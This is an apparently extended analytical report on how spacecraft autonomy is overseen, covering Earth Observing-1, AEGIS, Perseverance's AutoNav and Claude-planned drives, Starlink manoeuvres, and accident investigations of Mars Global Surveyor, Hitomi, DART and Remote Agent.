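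Only part of the package used machine learning. Its classifiers searched new images for volcanic heat, floods, ice and clouds. The team trained some of them as support vector machines, which learn a boundary between classes from labelled examples, while others used hand-written thresholds. A conventional planner then fitted new observations into the schedule, and another conventional program turned the plan into commands.

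On 7 May 2004, the satellite photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, at 13:40 GMT. By 14:47 the software had detected increased heat, and by 15:03 the planner had scheduled a second look and dropped an observation of another volcano, Stromboli. Operators learned of the change from a summary received at 15:58, 55 minutes after the planner made it. The satellite photographed Erebus again at 20:10, so they had about four hours to reverse the change if another radio contact was available. Under the old procedure, a second look would normally have taken 12 to 26 days.

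*Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2006) compares the steps in running the satellite before and after it gained onboard autonomy. In both cases, people ranked the science targets by hand when planning the week. After the change, the software chose among the ranked targets, scheduled the work, and selected replacement targets in response to events.

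The team gave the software more authority in stages. After tests on ground simulators, it tried each component separately in orbit and then ran 20 experiments, five for each of four tasks. It declared the technology validated in May 2004. Even five perfect runs of a task would rule out only failure rates above about 45 per cent, so most of the evidence came later, from more than 4,000 autonomous observations. Chien and colleagues describe developing and deploying the software incrementally but do not say how many versions there were, so the observations cannot be attributed to any one version.

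The package ran on the data recorder's processor, not the satellite's main computer, and checked commands against limits that the satellite's own fault protection also enforced. Its known weaknesses had little to do with learning. If a device switched on slightly early, the planner could count its power use twice and delete later activities to cover a shortage that did not exist. Commands from operators could also disrupt the schedule, because the planner could not account for the changes they caused and could automatically react in ways nobody wanted.

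Chien and colleagues credit the software with a hundredfold increase in science return per megabyte sent to Earth, and with saving more than $1 million a year. Much of the increase in science return came from sending only the relevant part of each image. The hundredfold figure is based on events that the satellite captured and excludes those that the classifiers missed in images it discarded.

### AEGIS on three Mars rovers

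After a drive, a Mars rover often has hours of daylight and power left before scientists receive pictures of its new surroundings. AEGIS, software from JPL, chooses targets for the rover's instruments during that time. On Curiosity and Perseverance, these instruments include a laser that turns tiny spots of rock into glowing gas, whose light reveals what the rock contains.

As JPL describes it, AEGIS is conventional software. It detects edges in a camera image and joins them into rock outlines. It then measures properties such as size, brightness and distance, discards unsuitable targets and ranks the rest against a profile that people have set.

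In AEGIS's first year of routine use on Curiosity, more than 93 per cent of the targets it chose were of the kind scientists preferred. Aiming blind, without an image of the new location, would have hit such material about 24 per cent of the time. Over the first four years, the figures were more than 86 per cent and less than 20 per cent. AEGIS therefore probably did somewhat worse after the first year, but blind aiming would have too, which suggests that the preferred rocks had become scarcer rather than that the software had deteriorated.

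Blind aiming is a fair baseline for hours when nobody on Earth has an image from which to choose targets, but this comparison does not show how well AEGIS chooses compared with geologists using the same image. JPL also reports that Curiosity's average number of laser shots per Martian day rose from 255 to 311 after AEGIS was introduced. JPL calls this a 25 per cent increase, but it works out to 22 per cent. Other changes in how the team used the rover may have contributed to the rise.

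Each of the three rovers began using AEGIS well after landing. Opportunity tried it in 2010, and Curiosity received its version in October 2015 and has used it routinely since May 2016. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a cautious start on Perseverance. The team began tests in March 2022, allowed regular use with standard settings that May, and let operators adjust the settings from February 2023. Perseverance's version can reuse images the rover has already taken and keeps its chosen targets in memory while the rover sleeps. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance.

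During one 83-day stretch of driving, the AEGIS software selected 56 of Perseverance's 112 laser targets and scientists selected the other 56. AEGIS selected every target in 12 of the 48 plans for that period. Its choices can also affect people's decisions. In one case, measurements of AEGIS targets indicated that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team wanted, so the team decided to drive on without taking a sample.

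Operators have also corrected for the software's weaknesses. After one drive, Perseverance stopped on a slope with the Sun in the camera's view, and AEGIS rejected every target it found. On later days, the team pointed the camera away from the west to keep the Sun out of view.

AEGIS has never triggered Perseverance's own protections against pointing the instrument at the Sun or firing the laser at the rover. AEGIS removes unsafe targets from its list first, and the rover still checks every command.

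### How much Perseverance drives itself

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance became the farthest-travelled vehicle on another world, at 45.22 kilometres. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that the rover used AutoNav to assess the terrain ahead for more than 90 per cent of that distance. Spirit and Opportunity, which had an earlier version, used it for about 5 per cent of theirs. Curiosity's share was about 6.2 per cent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

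A rover can assess the terrain without choosing its own path. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, divide the first 42.3 kilometres, up to 11 December 2025, by driving mode:

| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around hazards it detects and zones that people have marked as off limits | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Follows the planned path but stops if it detects an obstacle | 0.6% |
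| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth, whatever its own maps indicate | 23.4% |

Maimone and colleagues also state that Perseverance did more than 90 per cent of its driving autonomously. The higher figure probably includes about 6 kilometres on which AutoNav mapped the ground while the rover followed a path drawn by people. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) similarly reported that AutoNav "evaluated" 88 per cent of the first 17.7 kilometres. The 75 per cent figure is more useful for questions of oversight because it covers only the driving in which the software could depart from the human route.

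Even then, AutoNav only fills in the details of the day's plan, looking up to 15 metres ahead, as JPL explains.

The Perseverance team has given AutoNav more freedom over time, though not always because it had performed well. After 13 months and nearly 5 kilometres, scientists were eager to reach an ancient river delta more than 5 kilometres away, so the team prioritised autonomous driving and did less science along the way (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*).

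Engineers at first did not allow AutoNav to climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on the worst performance of a test rover in sand dunes. For two months in 2024, the rover could not use AutoNav at all because the ground was too steep or rocky for its limits. A special team ran large numbers of simulated drives, relaxed some limits and proposed changes to the software. The immediate reason for these changes was that the old limits had kept the rover from using AutoNav, though years of safe driving may have made the changes easier to approve.

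The resulting software update was approved in an unusual way. At a review before an upload, each approver states whether they accept the new version. Engineers could not finish the driving tests in time for the review because they had taken wheel motors from the test rover on Earth for endurance trials. The project postponed the review by six weeks, then uploaded the software with the untested new features switched off. Perseverance began using it in August 2025, and engineers could approve the remaining features one by one as they completed the tests.

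How often a team changes a rover's software depends partly on how much risk it will accept. Curiosity's team sent 13 small corrections, called hot patches, in the rover's first ten years, or about one every nine months. Perseverance's team has sent only two, about one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute the difference partly to greater caution, because NASA wanted Perseverance to survive long enough to meet a future lander that would collect its samples.

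Operators sometimes relax a safeguard to keep a rover moving. Perseverance tracks its own movement by comparing successive images, a method called visual odometry, which has worked 99.83 per cent of the time. But 34 failures, 42 per cent of the mission's total, occurred on a 75-metre stretch of almost featureless ground in late 2024 and halted two drives.

For the next drive, planners switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They reasoned that the ground was firm and that the rover could still free itself if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The drive succeeded, but a record of only the distance travelled would omit the planners' decision.

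### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's language model Claude had planned. Claude ran on Earth, never on the rover. It chose waypoints, the fixed points that divide a drive into stages, which human planners normally choose. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together give this sequence:

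1. Claude used images from orbit and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples. It built a route from ten-metre segments, revised it and wrote the commands.
2. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the values that describe the rover's condition and position.
3. Rover drivers reviewed the route and made minor edits. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers planned that part more precisely.
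4. The team sent the plan to Mars.
5. Perseverance followed the waypoints, with AutoNav available to steer it around obstacles between them.

According to Anthropic's account, people edited the AI's route before it went to Mars, so the statement in JPL's summary that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" applies only to the draft. Neither account mentions a second simulation after the edits. A reviewer would want one if the edits moved the rover closer to a hazard.

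Claude is a learned model, but its plan was not an onboard decision, because people could reject or change it before the rover moved. Light delay did not weaken that check. The main risk was that reviewers might trust a plausible route too readily, especially because engineers expect the tool to halve the time they spend on planning.

Two successful drives would rule out only failure rates above about 78 per cent for the whole process of planning, checking and driving. They are even weaker evidence about Claude's unedited routes. Engineers could test those routes by simulating them alongside routes drawn by human planners for the same ground, without telling the reviewers which were which.

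### Starlink's collision avoidance

SpaceX operates more than 11,000 Starlink communications satellites, which manoeuvre automatically to avoid collisions. It sends the US Federal Communications Commission a status report every six months under the orders that authorised the satellites. The satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, up from 148,696 in the previous six months, according to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, which takes its figures from the latest report.

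That is about 1,140 manoeuvres a day. People could hardly approve each one, so they exercise much of their control by setting the collision risk at which a satellite moves. *SpaceX за полгода выполнила 207 152 манёвра уклонения от столкновений Starlink* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article for the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Starlink's threshold is more than 300 times lower than the usual 1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3 million.

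The count can rise without orbits becoming more dangerous. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX reported 144,404 manoeuvres in an earlier half-year but had also lowered its threshold for making them. The count also does not measure how many collisions the satellites prevented, since most of the close approaches would have been misses anyway.

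The system depends on information from other operators. According to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches in six months that came within four hours of an unannounced manoeuvre by another satellite. Only about half of the operators whose manoeuvring satellites it encountered shared their flight paths. If two satellites collided after one moved without warning, investigators would have to examine both operators' decisions.

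A threshold is a written rule, but readers cannot tell from the manoeuvre counts whether any other part of the system is learned, who can cancel a manoeuvre, or how often anyone has done so. Still, regular reports to a regulator provide some accountability in Bovens's sense, and de Selding notes that few other constellation operators publish regular reports.

### Separating the software from its supervisors

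In all these cases, people kept control of the goals or limits. They ranked the satellite's targets each week, adjusted AEGIS's settings, planned the rover's day or set a threshold for collision risk. On the science missions, they widened the software's authority in steps and kept separate checks in place. They moved faster when they had less to lose. Chien and colleagues write that they could take more risk with Earth Observing-1 because its main mission was over.

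This supervision makes it difficult to judge the software from its results. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rover drives, 100 are over difficult ground. One program fails on one in five difficult drives and one in 500 easy ones. If people take over all the difficult drives, it will fail about twice in the remaining 900. A much better program that fails on one in 500 drives over any ground would fail about twice in all 1,000 drives without any help. Both programs would have a success rate of about 99.8 per cent.

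Perseverance's record has some of this bias, because AutoNav did no driving during the two months when the terrain exceeded its limits. Comparing AEGIS's 56 targets with the scientists' 56 would also be misleading, because the scientists generally chose theirs before a drive, while AEGIS chose its own afterwards, at a different place.

Perseverance's software, computer and way of being used all differed from those of earlier rovers, so comparing the rovers does not show how much the software contributed. Maimone and colleagues attribute Perseverance's progress partly to extra computing hardware and partly to a mission plan with long drives between sampling sites.

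Teams could learn more by recording what the software proposed before anyone edited it, and by noting when people chose not to use the software. They could also run it in shadow mode on days when people make the decisions. AEGIS, for example, could rank the rocks in an image from which geologists had already chosen. Tools for explaining past decisions would have more data if teams also kept these unused proposals.

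The supervisors change over a long mission as well. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left Perseverance's robotic operations team, shrinking it by 53 per cent before any replacements arrived, and only 40 per cent of them were replaced. The same software may perform differently when fewer or less experienced people plan its work, so a good record under the old team is weaker evidence of how the software will perform under the new one.

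### Why successful missions dominate the record

A spacecraft has to survive for years to build up a long operating record. Suppose ten spacecraft use the same software, and it destroys three of them in the first month while the other seven work for ten years. The survivors would account for more than 99 per cent of the total operating time, so someone who looked only at hours of use would conclude that the software was very safe.

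The choice of missions adds to this bias. Earth Observing-1 had completed over 27,000 observations, against an original goal of 1,000, by the time Sherwood and colleagues wrote about its software. Curiosity and Perseverance received AEGIS after a successful trial on Opportunity. Software that performs poorly in an early trial is less likely to be used on a second mission, and its developers have less reason to write about it.

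Most of the detailed accounts also come from people who built or operated the systems. They know the most about what happened, but they have an interest in the outcome. Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge that they funded scientists to help develop the Earth Observing-1 software partly in the hope that those scientists would promote it to their peers. The counts of targets and distances may still be accurate, but software that teams abandoned is probably reported less often. Mission failures are more likely to appear in accident investigations than in reviews of a system's performance.

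## Accident investigations involving uploaded changes and onboard autonomy

After a mission fails, investigators can establish facts that operating records usually omit, such as which check somebody skipped and why. Four cases are especially relevant. Operators lost a Mars orbiter and an X-ray telescope after sending them wrong settings, a NASA spacecraft ran into the satellite it was meant to approach, and an onboard planning program stopped partway through a test. None is known to have involved a learned model, so they are evidence about how organisations check changes and assign responsibility, not about how learned software fails.

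### Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor on 2 November 2006, after the spacecraft had worked for ten years. An internal board described the likely causes in *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a three-page preliminary report.

The orbiter had two redundant control systems, and operators meant to keep their settings identical. In a routine update in September 2005, they changed the setting for where the main antenna would point in contingency mode, a protective state similar to safe mode. They updated the two copies at different times and typed the number with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but a later memory readout revealed it, and the team decided to correct it. In June 2006 they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses.

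The misplaced data disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna setting. The consequences came five months later:

1. Operators sent commands to turn the panels away from the Sun to control their temperature. With the limits disabled, one panel drove against its mechanical stop.
2. The fault protection software treated the panel as stuck and put the orbiter into contingency mode.
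3. In that orientation, the Sun shone directly on one of the two batteries and overheated it.
4. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery. The other could not carry the load alone, and both probably ran down within 12 hours.
5. The corrupted setting pointed the antenna away from Earth, so controllers could not see any of this happening.

Controllers had one 13-minute contact after the panel jammed. They received numerous alarms, but the data also indicated that the panel was moving freely on its backup controller and that the orbiter was in no immediate danger. They called in engineers at once, but two hours later the signal was gone. Controllers had a better chance to catch the error in the five months before the jam, when another memory readout would probably have exposed the misplaced numbers.

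The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that those procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. It also criticised the fault protection and the lack of periodic reviews of the settings. NASA had cut the mission's budget and staff as it extended the mission. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk.

The board identified Lockheed Martin as the operator and credited an unnamed engineer at the company with finding the likely cause. It did not identify who entered the wrong addresses, or anyone responsible for keeping the procedures adequate. A lessons-learned entry that NASA issued that September mentions ten key recommendations from the board, but the three-page report does not list them. NASA's current rule on testing uplinked data dates only from 2019.

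### Hitomi

Hitomi, an X-ray telescope, broke up in orbit on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch. Of the four cases, it has the most detailed account, the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by its operator, the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA). The accident began with a false estimate of the satellite's rotation, and wrong thruster settings then led to the loss of the satellite.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, whose small errors build up over time. The software estimated that error by comparing the gyroscopes with a star tracker, a camera that works out orientation from the stars. After each turn to a new target, the software restarted the estimate, which began high and settled as star tracker readings arrived. On 26 March the tracker stopped giving readings just after the restart, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. When the tracker recovered, its readings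 differed from the calculated orientation by more than 1 degree, so the software rejected them, as designed. It therefore calculated that the stationary satellite was rotating and used the reaction wheels to counter this, which made the satellite rotate.

When the wheels neared their limit, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thrusters should have stopped the rotation and turned the solar panels to the Sun. Instead, they spun the satellite faster until the panels and a boom carrying instruments broke off.

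The thruster settings dated from February. Extending the boom would change the satellite's balance, so on 25 February, before the extension, JAXA and a support company decided to recalculate the settings, although the operating plan did not include this job. One software tool produced a table of 24 numbers, six of them negative. An operator had to enter these six into a second tool as positive numbers. There was no manual, and the operator, who had used the tools before but never for this job, did not know about the conversion.

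JAXA explains the effect with simplified figures. To turn the satellite in the negative direction around one axis, thrusters 2 and 4 should each fire for 100 seconds. With the wrong signs, the software calculated −100 seconds for each of them and zero for thrusters 1 and 3. To save fuel, it then subtracted the smallest of the four times, −100, from all of them, which added 100 seconds to each. Thrusters 2 and 4 ended up with zero and thrusters 1 and 3 with 100 seconds. This turned the satellite in the positive direction, so a command to slow a rotation could speed it up.

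The company had a simulator that could have tested the new settings. One employee verbally asked another to run a simulation but did not make clear that the thruster settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA ordered the upload on 28 February without confirming that the settings had been checked.

Four weeks passed before the satellite used those settings. That day, after it began to turn, it sent data to ground stations in Spain and Australia three times. The data showed the wrong orientation and abnormal temperatures, but JAXA was using these contacts only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the data. The satellite broke up nearly five hours after the first contact. It was only 575 kilometres up, so light delay was not a factor.

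The star tracker had behaved irregularly 19 times since launch, but the control team had made no substantive report to the institute's safety staff. Designers had considered automating the response to a long run of rejected star tracker readings, but left it to operators, who did not receive adequate instructions.

JAXA traced these failures to how it had organised the project. The project manager was also responsible for the scientific results, and the project had detailed requirements for observing but few for safety. JAXA decided that different people must hold the two jobs, contracts must define each organisation's responsibilities, and software must be independently checked. Operators would normally send only settings verified before launch, and would test any others on a simulator first.

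JAXA apologised to the public and to its partners. It did not name the operator or the manager, or mention any penalty for them. When it described the error, it referred only to "the support company", although its organisation chart listed NEC under operations support.

### DART

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005 to approach an older US military satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. DART could not receive commands. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes this as a deliberate choice, consistent with the aim of demonstrating autonomy.

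DART's navigation software estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimate with measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the GPS receiver's measurements. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, so the new estimate soon went wrong too, and the software reset itself about every three minutes. A setting called the gain controlled how much weight the software gave to measurements relative to its estimate. Late in development, the team had lowered the gain so much that the estimate could never recover. The thrusters wasted fuel by repeatedly firing to correct errors that did not exist.

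DART was supposed to switch to accurate distance measurements when it flew through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind its target, MUBLCOM. The sphere had a radius of 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than 2 metres, so it continued towards the target without an accurate distance. It hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres a second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

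DART had a collision-avoidance system, but it used the same faulty navigation data. The investigators recommended that future rendezvous craft sense collisions independently of their main navigation sensors.

Operators noticed navigation irregularities during the first eight hours and heavy fuel use later, but they could do nothing about either. Both spacecraft survived the collision, but DART met none of its 14 objectives for flying close to the target.

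Checks before launch could have exposed the problem. The team knew about the receiver's error but never installed the correction, and the simulator used perfectly accurate speed readings. Nobody properly tested the lowered gain with the flight hardware and software, and the investigators blamed this on pressure to keep the launch date. NASA managers had also ruled that examining raw test data was outside the scope of the agency's own oversight team.

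The DART investigators concentrated on organisational problems. They criticised training, reviews, communication with a foreign supplier and the way NASA had bought the mission, which left most design decisions to the contractor, Orbital Sciences. NASA Headquarters rejected the finding about procurement. NASA's safety office said the project had failed to follow existing engineering requirements. The Mars Global Surveyor board, by contrast, concluded that people had followed inadequate requirements. Scott Croomes, who chaired the DART investigation, said there was no single cause and that both the NASA and contractor teams had made mistakes, as Space.com reported in *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says*.

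Outsiders could not check the investigators' reasoning at the time. Space.com's *NASA Releases Summary of DART Mission Mishap* reports that NASA published a ten-page summary and withheld the 70-page report as sensitive, citing export controls. The news site NASA Watch later found the full report, or a version much longer than the summary, on a NASA website. NASA press sources told NASA Watch that the document contained nothing export-sensitive.

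### The Remote Agent fault

In May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent on its Deep Space 1 probe. The software made plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults, reasoning from rules and models that engineers had written. Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. The next morning it failed to shut down the probe's ion engine as expected, according to a JPL status report reprinted in Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999).

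Two of Remote Agent's tasks, running at the same time, had each begun waiting for a signal that only the other could send. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how such a fault can arise. A task checks for new events and, if it finds none, sleeps until it receives a signal. If the signal arrives between the check and the sleep, the task misses it and may wait indefinitely. Programmers prevent this with a critical section, which is code that other tasks cannot interrupt, but Remote Agent lacked one where it was needed.

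The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* quotes a team member's figure of about 3,000 runs on Earth. If those runs had been independent and representative, they would have suggested a failure rate below about 0.1 per cent, but the fault appeared within a day in space. The testers had not anticipated the timing conditions that caused it. Their most realistic test systems were also scarce. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the testers could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them.

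Two years earlier, in 1997, Havelund and colleagues had analysed another part of the program with a different method, model checking, which tries every possible order of events in a simplified version of the code. They found five errors, one of which had exactly the pattern that later stopped Remote Agent. Either nobody looked for that pattern in the rest of the code, or someone looked and missed it.

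Because the rest of the software and the spacecraft were still healthy, the ground team could use low-level commands to collect information before stopping the experiment. They had found the cause by late that afternoon, and on Friday they ran a new six-hour test that met the remaining 30 per cent of the objectives. They had also written a correction, but the mission decided not to send it because it had received too little testing and the fault was very unlikely to recur. The Mars Global Surveyor team, by contrast, sent a faulty correction for a harmless difference.

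No independent board appears to have published a report on the Remote Agent fault. The official validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment* by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, came from the team that built and ran the software. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that developers often fixed bugs without entering them in the formal reporting system, so the records omit some of the bugs the team had already seen.

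### Who answered for the four failures

| Case | What changed | Who checked it | When the ground could have noticed | Where the published accounts place the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Antenna setting, sent to the wrong addresses | The operations team, with inadequate procedures | During the five months before the loss | Procedures, spacecraft design and the management of a long mission |
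| Hitomi | Thruster settings, sent after launch | Nobody ran the simulation or confirmed that it had been run | During the preceding four weeks, and in three contacts on the day | JAXA's project organisation and its division of work with companies |
| DART | Gain, lowered before launch | Nobody tested it adequately | Before launch; operators in flight could only watch | NASA and its contractor; Headquarters disputed one finding |
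| Remote Agent | Nothing; the fault was already in the code | Developers and testers, in over 300 hours of tests | When the engine kept running | A missing protection in the code, and the limits of testing |

None of these accounts names the person who made the error. Investigators have a good reason for this, since people who fear punishment may hide what happened, and NASA's stated aim in such inquiries is to prevent similar accidents. Identifying a cause is also different from establishing legal fault. However, the reports also don't name the managers who accepted the risk, and all three formal investigations took place within the agencies that ran the missions. In Bovens's terms, the organisations explained themselves and JAXA changed its rules, but an outsider cannot tell from these reports whether any individual faced consequences.

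In both cases that involved an upload, the wrong settings caused the most damage after the spacecraft had entered a protective mode. The operators had changed settings that this mode relied on without testing it with the new values, even in simulation. Both cases are a strong argument for testing a spacecraft's emergency behaviour after every change that could affect it.

### NASA's count of software incidents

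Four cases are too few to show how common such errors are. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) sorts 47 incidents since 1962, most involving spacecraft, rockets or aircraft, by how the software failed. The software produced wrong output in 41 of the 47 incidents and stopped producing output in the other six. Restarting it would have solved the problem in only four. Prokop later extended the list in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*.

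| Where the error arose | 47 incidents, to 2021 | 55 incidents, to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Code or logic | 29 (62%) | 32 (58%) |
| Stored data | 7 (15%) | 9 (16%) |
| Sensor input | 7 (15%) | 8 (15%) |
| Commands from operators | 4 (9%) | 6 (11%) |

These counts come from the lists of incidents. The 2023 abstract gives 13 per cent for stored data and 30 per cent for missing code, but the list supports 36 per cent for missing code.

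The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Prokop files Mars Global Surveyor, Hitomi and DART under code or logic, although operators had sent wrong data to the first two, but counts the very similar loss of Viking 1 as a command error. Viking 1, a Mars lander, was lost in 1982 when a command meant to improve battery charging overwrote data for pointing the antenna. Reclassifying Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi as data or command errors would raise the combined share of those two categories in the first list from 23 to 28 per cent.

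The list leaves out root causes, so it cannot show how often haste or unclear responsibility contributed. It also doesn't count missions in which the software worked, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it. It omits Remote Agent but includes other incidents that ended without serious loss. The list is most useful as a warning against relying on a restart, which will not help if it reloads the same bad settings or badly trained model. Retraining a model is an extreme form of adapting software by changing its data instead of rewriting it. Prokop also expects errors in configuration data and version management to become more important as engineers adapt software this way.

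### The same mistakes with a retrained model

The organisational findings would apply to a learned model with little change. A busy team can skip a simulation, give an unclear spoken instruction or lose experienced staff whatever kind of software it is updating. But the investigators studied missions that had gone wrong and did not compare them with missions whose teams skipped the same checks without harm. Their findings therefore show that these weaknesses can contribute to a loss, but not how much each one raises the risk.

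Operators could also send a retrained model to the wrong memory address. A good defence is to read the file back and compare it with the approved copy, which works as well for a neural network as for an antenna setting. This check confirms that the right file arrived intact, but not that the model works well.

Checking the values by eye would not work for a neural network. An engineer who knew the rule could have spotted the six unwanted minus signs among Hitomi's 24 thruster numbers. A network such as SpIRIT's cloud detector has millions of parameters, or weights, any of which can be positive or negative, and nobody knows what any particular one should be. The simulation that Hitomi's team skipped would still work because it tests behaviour, and it becomes more important when engineers can't inspect the settings. They can give a learned controller a simulated spinning satellite and see whether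 its commands slow the spin.

Rare situations would also be harder to test with a neural network. Someone with the right documents could have listed which of Mars Global Surveyor's functions used the overwritten addresses. But nobody can tell from a retrained network's weights which rare behaviour has changed, so the team would have to repeat its emergency tests as well as its routine ones.

Engineers could search all of Remote Agent's code for one faulty pattern. They can still do this with the ordinary code that runs a machine-learning model and passes on its commands, but a bad weight in the model has no recognisable pattern to search for. They could instead check whether other models trained on the same data make the same mistake.

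Explaining a loss afterwards would be harder too. The Lockheed Martin engineer could trace the loss of an orbiter to one misdirected command, even though the orbiter no longer responded. DART's investigators reran test data with the original gain and showed that the cycle of resets would have stopped. If a retrained model caused an accident, investigators could run the old and new versions on the same recorded inputs and perhaps show that the update was responsible, but they probably could not identify one wrong number and explain how it got there. If the model had adapted on board and the spacecraft had not sent back its latest weights, they would not even have the version that failed.

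## Case studies of decision records and assigned authority

After a gap in contact, operators have to judge the spacecraft's decisions from the data it saved and can send. They also need to know who authorized those decisions and is accountable for them. Few missions have published much about their decision records or who held authority, so most of the evidence comes from studies with mock-ups and test data, audits of paperwork, and untested proposals.

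### Operating a spacecraft that makes its own plans

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, asked how a JPL team would run a spacecraft that does its own planning. They imagined a tour of Neptune and its moon Triton, where a signal takes about four hours to arrive, the data link is slow and each flyby is short. If a plume erupts from Triton during a flyby, the spacecraft itself has to decide whether to interrupt its mapping.

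Operators would send this spacecraft ranked goals instead of timed commands. The team designed tools for each stage of the work:

1. **State the intent.** Scientists enter goals, priorities and conditions, such as photographing a plume only if the onboard detector finds one. The team also estimates what might vary, such as the chance of a camera fault.
2. **Predict the outcomes.** A simulator runs the goals thousands of times under different conditions and groups similar results.
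3. **Reconstruct the decisions.** Operators compare the data from the spacecraft with the closest group of predictions, look for unexpected events and read the planner's messages about its choices.

Reconstruction is harder with a planner than with a fixed list of commands. A fixed list gives one prediction, so a departure from it suggests a fault. A planner may produce a very different but still acceptable plan after a small change in conditions. It can also hide a failing part by planning around it, as Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, a summary of JPL's two-year investigation. If a battery weakens, for example, the spacecraft may drop a few low-priority tasks and otherwise appear healthy.

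Some of the data will never arrive, because details of the planner's reasoning must share limited link capacity with scientific results. The 2021 paper proposes filling the gaps by calculation. Suppose the spacecraft passes Triton ten times and reports no plumes. The detector may be working, or someone may have set its threshold so high that it never reports any. If operators expect a visible plume on 30 per cent of passes, and expect a working detector to find 90 per cent of them, the chance that a working detector reports nothing in ten passes is (1 − 0.27)¹⁰, or about 4 per cent. A threshold error that seemed 5 per cent likely beforehand is now about 55 per cent likely. If operators expect plumes on only 5 per cent of passes, the error is only about 8 per cent likely. With these invented numbers, the conclusion depends mainly on how often operators assume plumes are visible, and Triton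 has hardly been observed.

### What the operators needed

The researchers tested click-through mock-ups of the tools with six people over three days. Two were project members who already knew the scenario, and the other four worked on JPL flight projects. The participants learned of a new plume on Triton and planned to photograph it if it was still active. They then received the flyby results, in which the researchers had included a camera reset. The spacecraft had photographed the new plume and the less important of the two targets already in the plan, but had missed the more important one.

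To judge that choice fairly, operators had to know about the reset and what the spacecraft could still do afterwards, because the choice would look like a mistake from the pictures alone.

Participants also wanted detailed predictions earlier. They had first assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three observations, and learned only later that it did so in 2 per cent of the simulations. One scientist felt that a colleague's addition had compromised an observation, whose chance of success fell from almost 100 per cent to 70 per cent. Scientists argued about how to rank observations, rather than which to include as under the old way of working, because the cut-off would depend on events at Triton. Someone may later have to justify that ranking, so the team should keep it with the other records.

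A test with six people and one scenario can show what information is missing, but not how often operators would reach the right conclusion. JPL later assessed the tools over two cycles of planning and review, and Castano and colleagues concluded in 2023 that operators could confidently interpret the software's decisions. Because operators can be confident and still be wrong, a stronger test would hide a fault in some runs and count how often operators found it.

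Steve Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that Onboard Planner took control of the Mars rover Perseverance in October 2023. By December 2025, it had operated for more than 700 Martian days and executed over 12,000 activities requested by scientists and engineers, or about 17 a day. These figures show that the rover's team relies on the planner, but they don't measure how well the team can explain the planner's choices.

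### Explaining a fault detector from the inside

The planner in the JPL study works from goals and priorities that people wrote, so operators can start from those when explaining its choices. A neural network has no such list, but *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, April 2026) describes a way to extract clues from inside one. The network in that study monitors the reaction wheels that turn a satellite.

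They trained it on about 850,000 short stretches of normal data from an ESA Earth observation mission, with 16 measurements from four wheels. The network compresses each stretch and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds normal data well and unusual data badly, so a large error raises an alarm. After an alarm, a second program calculates what the researchers call a peephole:

1. It condenses the signals entering the network's compressed layer into 50 numbers.
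2. It estimates how likely those numbers are to belong to each of 50 clusters found in earlier data.
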